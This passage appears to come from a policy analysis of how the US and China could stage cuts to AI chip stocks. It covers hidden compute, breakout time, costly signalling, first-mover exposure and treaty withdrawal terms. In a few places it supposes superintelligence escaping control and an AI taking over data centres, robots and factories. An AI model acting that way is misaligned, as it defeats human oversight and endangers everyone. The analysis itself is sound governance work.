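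Some critics of Plan A would destroy many existing chips, along with the factories and lithography machines that make them. One argued online that this would be easier to enforce than restrictions on research, since governments would only have to watch for new chip factories. A member of the Plan A team thought the idea might be as good as Plan A or better, but warned that some chips could stay hidden. A secret project with 100,000 chips would matter little if the world kept its data centres, but if they were dismantled, the project might improve its methods ten- or a hundredfold over a decade and come within a few years of automating AI research, while official talks on how to restart dragged on.

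The critic answered that governments frightened enough to blow up their own chip factories would probably not want a secret project. If one did start, he put the chance that spies would discover it at over 70%, and he expected bombing to follow. He also argued that a more capable AI could do less harm in a world without large data centres, robots and automated factories for it to take over. Under Plan A, a secret project that produced the smartest model might be able to seize and use some of the vast legal stock.

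A third participant disputed the argument from motives, saying that each country could still gain an advantage by building an AI slightly more powerful than was good for the world. Countries that feared AI more would agree on a lower limit, then be tempted to cheat on that limit. Powell's work on commitment problems supports this objection, since a shared fear of war doesn't remove the gain from being stronger than a rival. But shared fear makes governments more willing to punish a breach, which makes cheating riskier.

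The critic also claimed that AI chips mostly break after about five years of use. He gave no data, and chips run gently with spare parts might last much longer. If he is roughly right, a 14-year project would wear out its chips before it finished unless it could replace them, which would be very hard with the factories closed. Wear would not improve the honest side's relative position, because its permitted chips would fail at the same rate.

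Deep cuts have other drawbacks. The Plan A team has run about ten role-playing exercises in which the United States and China start by agreeing on something like the plan. Kokotajlo says that in roughly two of them, things went wrong after the players tried to limit compute without seeing what it was used for. They kept cutting the compute available for AI development but made little progress on safety in several years. Then a new American administration lifted the limits and raced to superintelligence, which escaped control. The players invented these outcomes, so they are weak evidence about what governments would do, but they illustrate how a deep cut can use up years without making the restart any safer.

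### How deep to go at each stage

The safe depth of a cut depends on how large the hidden stock might be and how much of the permitted stock the honest country holds. Let x be the hidden stock as a share of the world's compute before the deal, s the honest country's share of the permitted stock, and R the ratio it wants between its own chips and the hidden ones. The permitted stock, as a share of the original world total, should not fall below

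k = R × x / s

The table uses R = 10 because that ratio keeps 90% of the warning in a training race. It shows the lowest stock for a country with half the permitted chips and for one with a fifth, China's share in the scenario.

| Hidden share of world compute | Where the figure comes from | Lowest stock if the honest country holds half | Lowest stock if it holds a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Bottom of Plan A's range | 2% | 5% |
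| 0.75% | Plan A's median | 15% | 38% |
| 1.4% | Top of Plan A's range | 28% | 70% |
| 3.3% | Epoch AI's median for chips that evaded export controls, if all stayed hidden | 66% | No cut is safe |

A careful government would use the top of the range, because underestimating hidden chips would do far more harm than keeping some extra permitted ones. Under Plan A's estimates, two equal countries could then cut their chips by about 70% at first. China could cut only 30% before it had reason to worry about American cheating on the same scale, though the team's estimate is for Chinese diversion and there may be no good reason to expect the same figure for the United States. Equal percentage cuts would therefore leave the country with fewer chips more exposed.

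If research takes up most of a breakout, a tenfold advantage in speed requires a hundred times as many chips. Two equal countries could then cut to 20% only if the hidden share were no more than 0.1%. At Plan A's median, the honest country would not have a tenfold advantage even before any cut. Negotiators who take this view would have to reduce the uncertainty about hidden chips before making cuts.

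Sealing chips instead of destroying them allows a deeper cut. If the honest country has 1 million chips running and another 99 million under seal, it could restart the sealed ones in one to four weeks. Against a cheater with 500,000 hidden chips and a 33-week run, it could then discover the breach as late as about week 29 and still respond in time, compared with week 17 if it had destroyed them. This is Schell's deterrence by the ability to rebuild. But the cheater can break its own seals too, which cuts the time needed for an open breach to a month or less. Schelling's "nervous world" would look much like this, with two governments keeping crews ready to switch the chips back on and watching for signs that the other was about to do so.

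Later stages could go deeper as inspections lowered the upper estimate of hidden chips. To bring the floor for two equal countries from 28% down to about 3%, inspectors would have to show that no more than 0.14% of the original stock was hidden. How much clean inspections help depends on how likely inspectors are to find a secret project if one exists. Suppose the parties initially see a 20% chance that one does. If inspectors would have a 50% chance of finding it each year, three years without a finding reduce the parties' estimate to about 3%. If they would have only a 10% chance each year, the estimate is still about 15%, and three years without a finding would be a poor reason to destroy another tranche of chips.

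## Which reductions expose the first mover least

When two countries agree to destroy a tranche of chips, one of them may have to go first. It then has fewer chips than its rival until the rival follows. If the rival never does, the first mover stays behind until it can replace what it destroyed. Its exposure is what it has lost, multiplied by how long it must do without:

exposure = loss × (waiting time + reversal time)

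The waiting time starts when the country takes the step and ends when it concludes that its rival will not follow. If a step slows a country's progress by 10%, and the country waits three months and then needs another month to undo the step, it loses a tenth of four months' progress, or about twelve days.

A first mover can keep its exposure small by choosing a step it can undo quickly, but such a step adds little to its breakout time and so does little to protect its rival. Dismantling a chip factory would protect the rival for years, but would also leave the first mover exposed for years if nobody followed.

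A step can also reassure a rival by showing what the first mover intends. This reassurance depends on how much a country that meant to cheat would have given up by taking the step.

### When a risky step is worth taking

Kydd (2000) studied how states that distrust each other can reassure one another with costly signals, which are actions that a state with bad intentions would not want to copy. He found that reassurance works if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of cooperation. He applied this to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, whose overtures to the United States succeeded only when he sent costly signals, such as withdrawing from Afghanistan and eastern Europe.

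Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, tested a later version of the model in the laboratory. A benign state would rather cooperate with a cooperative rival than exploit it, and a hostile state would rather exploit it. They gave the outcomes these values:

| Outcome | Value to a benign state | Value to a hostile state |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| It defects while the other cooperates | 1 | 2 |
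| Both defect | 0 | 0 |
| It cooperates while the other defects | −1 | −1 |

The two sides play twice, and neither knows the other's type. A weight, α, multiplies the values in the first round, so it measures how much is at stake in the first step compared with the main exchange. Each side believes the other is benign with probability t.

A hostile state that pretends to cooperate in the first round gives up α, whatever the other side does. With probability t, it then gains 2 in the second round by exploiting a benign rival. It will drop the pretence if α is greater than 2t. A benign state that cooperates in the first round gains α if the other is benign, loses α if the other is hostile, and expects a further 2t from the second round. When t is below one half, it will cooperate as long as α is less than 2t / (1 − 2t). When α is between those two values, each side can tell the other's type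 from its first move.

| Chance that the other side is benign | Smallest first step that exposes a hostile state | Largest first step a benign state will risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% of the main exchange | 25% |
| 25% | 50% | 100% |
| 40% | 80% | 400% |

The less the countries trust each other, the smaller the first step has to be and the more precisely they have to choose its size. Suppose each country gives up half its chips in the main exchange, and the values rise in proportion to the chips given up. With trust at 10%, the first step should be a cut of 10% to 12.5%. Different values would give different percentages, but a suitable range exists at any level of trust above zero.

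In Yoder and Haynes's experiment, cooperative signals worked best at intermediate stakes, as the model predicts, but the effect was much weaker than expected. Even the best signals left players with considerable doubt, and pairs of benign players often ended up competing. Low initial trust also made cooperation harder, although the model implies that a smaller first step should make up for it. Laboratory players are a poor stand-in for governments with intelligence services, but the results are a reason not to expect one well-chosen step to settle a rival's doubts.

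Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, explains why good signals are scarce. A signal only needs to hurt a dishonest sender, so the ideal first step would leave an honest country unharmed. But most reassurance signals, including destroying chips, also make an honest sender more vulnerable. The receiver may also misread the motive. A country that seals chips it had no electricity to run gives up nothing, and a rival who suspects this will discount the gesture.

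Admitting inspectors comes closer to the ideal, because they could ruin a secret project and an honest country has none. Inspections could still expose an honest country's other secrets. Daley (2026) notes in *Proving the Negative* that monitoring a large cluster could reveal how fast a state can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national security work.

### Six possible first steps

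The next table compares six steps that one of two equal countries might take first. The assumptions are that the first mover waits three months while its rival carries on, that compute doubles every six months (as Gan also assumes), and that methods improve threefold each year.

| First step | Reversal time | Loss if the rival does not follow | Value as assurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halting large training runs for three months | Hours to days | Up to three months of progress | Low: adds only days to breakout time |
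| Sealing 10% of chips | One to four weeks | 10% of compute for three to four months | Low: easy to check but quick to undo |
| Destroying 10% of chips | Four to six weeks of new deliveries | 10% of compute, falling to 5% after six months | Moderate: hard to fake if inspectors know the total |
| Halting its own chip production | Six months to a year | Its rival has 2.8 to 5.7 times as many chips when production resumes | High: visible and slow to undo |
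| Deleting its best model | One to six months | Its advantage over the best open-weight model, until it retrains | Very low: the rival cannot confirm it |
| Stopping research on methods | Days to weeks | It needs about a third more compute for the same result | Low: hard to observe |

Sealing a tenth of the chips sets the first mover back much less than halting all its large training runs. Under Gan's rule that quadrupling compute doubles research speed, 10% fewer chips slow research by about 5%. Over four months, that loses about six days of progress, compared with up to three months for the halt. However, a halt with a fixed end date caps the loss in advance, and the country can resume without declaring that the talks have failed.

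Destroying chips exposes a country less than one might expect if its factories keep running. When both countries add the same number of chips, the first mover never makes up the ones it destroyed, but they become a shrinking share of the total. If the two countries start with equal stocks and the rival's stock doubles every six months, a first mover that destroys 10% of its chips is 5% behind after six months and 2.5% behind after a year. The rival's reassurance fades at the same rate, so it has little reason to offer much in return.

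Halting chip production is the most dangerous step to take alone. By the time the first mover has waited three months and spent six months to a year restarting its factories, its rival's chip stock has kept doubling. By the same rule, the rival can do research 1.7 to 2.4 times as fast. The step is much more attractive if both countries take it together, because neither loses ground and each can see whether the other is complying. *AI breakout time*, the September 2026 proposal for setting a pause by breakout time, points out that ASML makes only about 60 of its most advanced lithography machines a year, at $200 million to $400 million each, so their sales are far easier to trace than sales of $40,000 chips.

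A country could make going first less dangerous by keeping its factories running and storing the new chips under joint monitoring. If its rival didn't follow, it could install them within one to three months. A country that imports its chips could store its deliveries in the same way. Storing new chips would earn the first mover less credit than closing factories, but its loss would be much closer to the loss from sealing chips.

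Deleting a model is the worst first move of the six, because the first mover gives up something valuable and its rival still has to assume that a copy survives. Stopping research has a similar defect. The teams can restart within weeks, but the first mover loses the improvements they would have made, and inspectors would struggle to show that the work had stopped. The first mover can recover part of the loss by copying the rival's methods if the rival publishes them or fails to protect them.

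### Ten million chips each

Suppose two countries each have 10 million H100e, and each could put all of its chips into a single training run of 10^29 FLOP. At the chip speed and utilisation that Scher and colleagues assume, the run takes 117 days. If one country destroys a share x of its chips and the other does nothing, the first mover's run takes a fraction x / (1 − x) longer. The last column applies Gan's rule to research that uses the same chips.

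| Share destroyed | Chips left | Length of the run | Extra training time | Extra research time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 million | 117 days | None | None |
| 10% | 9 million | 130 days | 11% | 5% |
| 20% | 8 million | 146 days | 25% | 12% |
| 30% | 7 million | 167 days | 43% | 20% |
| 50% | 5 million | 234 days | 100% | 41% |
| 90% | 1 million | 3.2 years | 900% | 216% |

Each additional million chips destroyed lengthens the run by more than the one before, from 13 days for the first million to 39 for the fifth. A country that destroys half of its chips before its rival destroys any gives the rival a head start of nearly four months, compared with less than two weeks if it destroys a tenth.

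The countries could reach 5 million chips each in five equal rounds, with the same country always going first and the other matching it before the next round. In the first round, the first mover's run would take 11% longer than its rival's, because it would have 9 million chips to the rival's 10 million. In the last round, with 5 million against 6 million, the gap would be 20%. To keep the gap at 11%, the countries would have to cut a tenth of their remaining chips each round, and they would need seven rounds to reach the target.

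The reductions work better if the countries take turns having more chips. Country A first destroys half a million chips. Country B then destroys a million, leaving it half a million below A, after which A destroys a million too. Neither country is ever more than half a million chips behind, and the gap in training time never exceeds 10%. The countries also share the risk, which might make the arrangement easier to defend at home.

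The exposure almost disappears if both countries destroy small batches of chips at the same hour, each in front of the other's inspectors. With batches of 100,000 chips, a country whose rival stops halfway through a batch loses one to five days on the run. But reaching 5 million takes 50 batches, or nearly a year at one a week, and the countries would also have to limit new chips during that year. At the growth rate in Gan's model, a country with 10 million chips adds about 270,000 in the first week, so weekly batches of 100,000 would not stop its stock from growing.

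Kydd's argument points to a weakness in simultaneous steps. A hostile country can match every batch because doing so gives up no advantage over its rival. The rival loses little, but it also learns little about the hostile country's intentions. This may not matter much for chips, since inspectors can count each batch. But steps that inspectors cannot check, such as deleting models, require trust. Before attempting one of those, a government might sensibly take a modest risk by reducing its chips first, to see whether the other side reciprocates.

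### Leaders, followers and equals

So far the two countries have been equal. A country in the lead can give up more, because it can stop for a while without being overtaken. In Gan's main example, a leader that halts stays ahead for twelve months, but the follower gains ground from the first day. In the simple version of his model, a one-month halt shrinks the capability gap by 16% and a three-month halt by 41%.

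The leader should not plan to use the full twelve months. Scher and colleagues think the nearest Chinese company might catch up about six months into a pause by the United States alone. Finke puts the American lead at about seven months. A three-month halt would be safe on either estimate, though the leader would have a much smaller lead afterward.

Slowing down instead of stopping carries a similar risk. Gan finds that if the leader advances more slowly than the follower's own research, the follower eventually overtakes it unless the leader finishes development first. Even a slowdown that preserves the lead shortens the time the leader would later have to answer a breach.

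An equal has no lead to absorb a pause. If it halts for three months and its rival does not, it falls three months behind. The same is true of companies that are nearly level. Lawfare quotes Anthropic's admission that a unilateral pause "would change who the front-runner is". A follower that halts falls further behind, but it can recover some of the ground later because the leader has more for it to copy.

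The country best able to go first may therefore have the least reason to want an agreement. Daley observes that a country expecting its large lead in AI to become permanent would lose by giving its rival warning, so it has no incentive to join in monitoring. The country behind might welcome monitoring. He thinks an agreement is most plausible when neither side can be sure that a temporary lead will last. The size of the lead also matters most then, because the leader can give up some of it by halting before it disappears.

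A follower has a different difficulty, because the leader expects it to grow stronger. Yoder argues that a rising state's cooperation is weak evidence of how it will behave later, since it may be cooperating only until it is strong enough to stop. By this reasoning, a follower that halts training while it is behind does little to show the leader what it will do once they are level. It would reassure the leader more by limiting its future strength, for example by putting its new chips into joint storage.

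The two countries might therefore exchange different steps. The leader could halt its large training runs for three months while the follower put three months' deliveries of chips into storage. Each would give up something it can spare for a short time and the other values. Negotiators would find it harder to agree that the two steps were equal than to count matching piles of chips, and each government would face critics at home who thought it had given up more than the other.

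### A staged path into an agreement

Scher and colleagues describe one possible route from today's position to their full agreement. They call it a hypothetical scenario and do not recommend it. It has six stages:

| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1. First declarations | The American and Chinese leaders issue a joint statement, promise not to be the first to attack critical infrastructure with AI-driven cyberattacks, and start tracking chips |
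| 2. Disclosure | Each side reports every year, in confidence, on its most consequential AI systems and data centres, and gives notice of large training runs |
| 3. Negotiated limits | They negotiate a ceiling on training, control of chips and restrictions on research, and test ways of checking how chips are used |
| 4. Full agreement | The measures take effect |
| 5. Preparation | Governments and researchers work on the problems that make superintelligence dangerous |
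| 6. Superintelligence | The world puts the solutions into practice and develops it safely |

The early stages are in a sensible order for limiting the first mover's exposure. A country gives up little by making a promise about cyberattacks and loses little by breaking it, so the promise offers little reassurance. The disclosures in stage 2 are more useful because they shorten the wait in later stages. A country that knows where its rival's data centres are can find out sooner whether the rival has carried out its part.

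Disclosure, however, exposes the first mover permanently. A government can break a seal or restart a factory, but it can't take back the locations of its data centres once a rival knows them. The loss may also grow with time. Daley warns that a rival could store the data and analyse it later with better AI systems. The path limits the damage by leaving model weights and algorithms out of the reports. Exchanging reports at the same time would also help.

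Nuclear negotiators once made progress by starting with the tests they could check from a distance. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. They never agreed on a number. According to Daley, the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed intrusive inspection. A first AI agreement could likewise begin with limits that inspectors can verify at large data centres, and leave research and deletion until later.

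Most of the exposure in the scenario comes in stage 4, when the training ceiling, chip monitoring and research restrictions all take effect, in an order the scenario does not specify. Placing chips under monitoring would reduce the parties' computing power fairly little, because owners could still use the chips for permitted work. Inspectors could convert sites with more than 10,000 H100e in place, while clusters of fewer than 1,000 would have to move to shared facilities. A country would lose more by halting large training runs and research while its rival secretly continued.

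The parties could split stage 4 into smaller steps, ordered from quickest to slowest to reverse. They might begin with a joint halt to large runs that lapses after three months unless both renew it, then put new chips into joint storage, and then seal existing chips in matching batches. Restrictions on research could follow once the inspectors had gained experience. If the parties went further than the draft and destroyed chips or deleted models, they would do so last. Each country would then have seen its rival complete the easily reversed steps before it took a step that is hard to undo.

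That order would also take longer, and Scher and colleagues warn that chips will spread further the longer an agreement is delayed. A group of scientists spent two decades developing the monitoring system for the 1996 nuclear test ban, and Daley thinks AI would need short, repeated rounds of joint testing instead. If developers really are a year or two from AI that can improve itself, a careful sequence could still be in its early stages when they build it. The parties could reduce this risk by starting the joint halt during stage 2, since the halt is easy to undo.

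The draft agreement also leaves existing chips running, although Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this might make breakout time too short. They estimate that if the world decommissioned its AI chips and the supply chain behind them, a country might need a decade or more to build what it needed for a breakout. Decommissioning is the strongest protection available to two countries acting together. A country that did it alone would need just as long to recover, so no government should take this step ahead of its rival.

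### How a limit should end

Governments will accept more exposure if they know how to get out. Finke examined eight earlier treaties and found that none set conditions for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. They mostly covered what happens when one party wants to leave early.

He recommends a fixed five-year term for an agreement that caps training compute. During that time a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits, covering AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the parties couldn't agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Until then, a party could withdraw only in extraordinary circumstances and with four months' notice.

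A fixed end date is easy to verify and has many precedents. But companies that expected the limits to lapse would spend the final months preparing, and lobbyists would know when to press their case. A rival would also have the least to lose by cheating in the last round of cooperation. Scher and colleagues avoid this by giving their agreement no end date and having a conference review it every three years. In Gan's example, the time to answer a breach halves within two years, so a review after three could come too late.

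Finke based his notice period on how quickly a country outside the agreement could become a threat. In his example, an outsider that was well behind obtains enough chips for a training run at the ceiling and starts building a data centre. The fastest such site so far took around four months to build, so members should be free to respond by the time it is ready. Four months is at the 28th percentile of notice periods in 86 international agreements. The New START nuclear treaty required three months' notice, its predecessor START required six, and the Paris climate agreement requires a year.

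That reasoning sets an upper limit on the notice period. The period also needs a lower limit, so that the remaining parties can undo their own reductions before the departing country is free to race. It should last at least as long as the slowest reversal of any limit in force, and the remaining parties should be able to start reversing as soon as they receive notice. Four months is enough while the agreement only caps training runs or keeps chips sealed or in storage. The parties would need six to eleven months once they have destroyed large numbers of chips, and years once they have dismantled factories.

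The notice period should therefore grow with each stage, but the outsider's data centre would still be ready in about four months. No single notice period can satisfy both requirements once the parties have made deep cuts. Before destroying many of their own chips, the parties would have to bring every country able to build a large data centre into the agreement, or control the chips that outsiders can buy. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

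Scher and colleagues require a country to give twelve months' notice before withdrawing. During that year, it must also hand over its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment to a body its former partners approve, or make them permanently unusable. The remaining parties would then have no reason to undo their own cuts. The notice period therefore has to match the time needed to dismantle the equipment, not the time needed to rebuild it. Scher and colleagues admit that this condition goes beyond what they could readily find in earlier treaties.

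A government might hesitate to sign an agreement if leaving it meant giving up its AI industry. Finke argues that the less freedom an agreement leaves its members, the more likely they are to violate it. Such a requirement also depends on other countries being able to enforce it against the one that leaves. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and international sanctions have not stopped its weapons programme.

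Notice periods also don't protect against a country that stops complying without formally withdrawing. Russia, accusing the United States of violations, suspended its participation in New START without invoking the withdrawal clause. An agreement could treat a suspension as notice of withdrawal, so that the other side could begin undoing its own reductions the same day.
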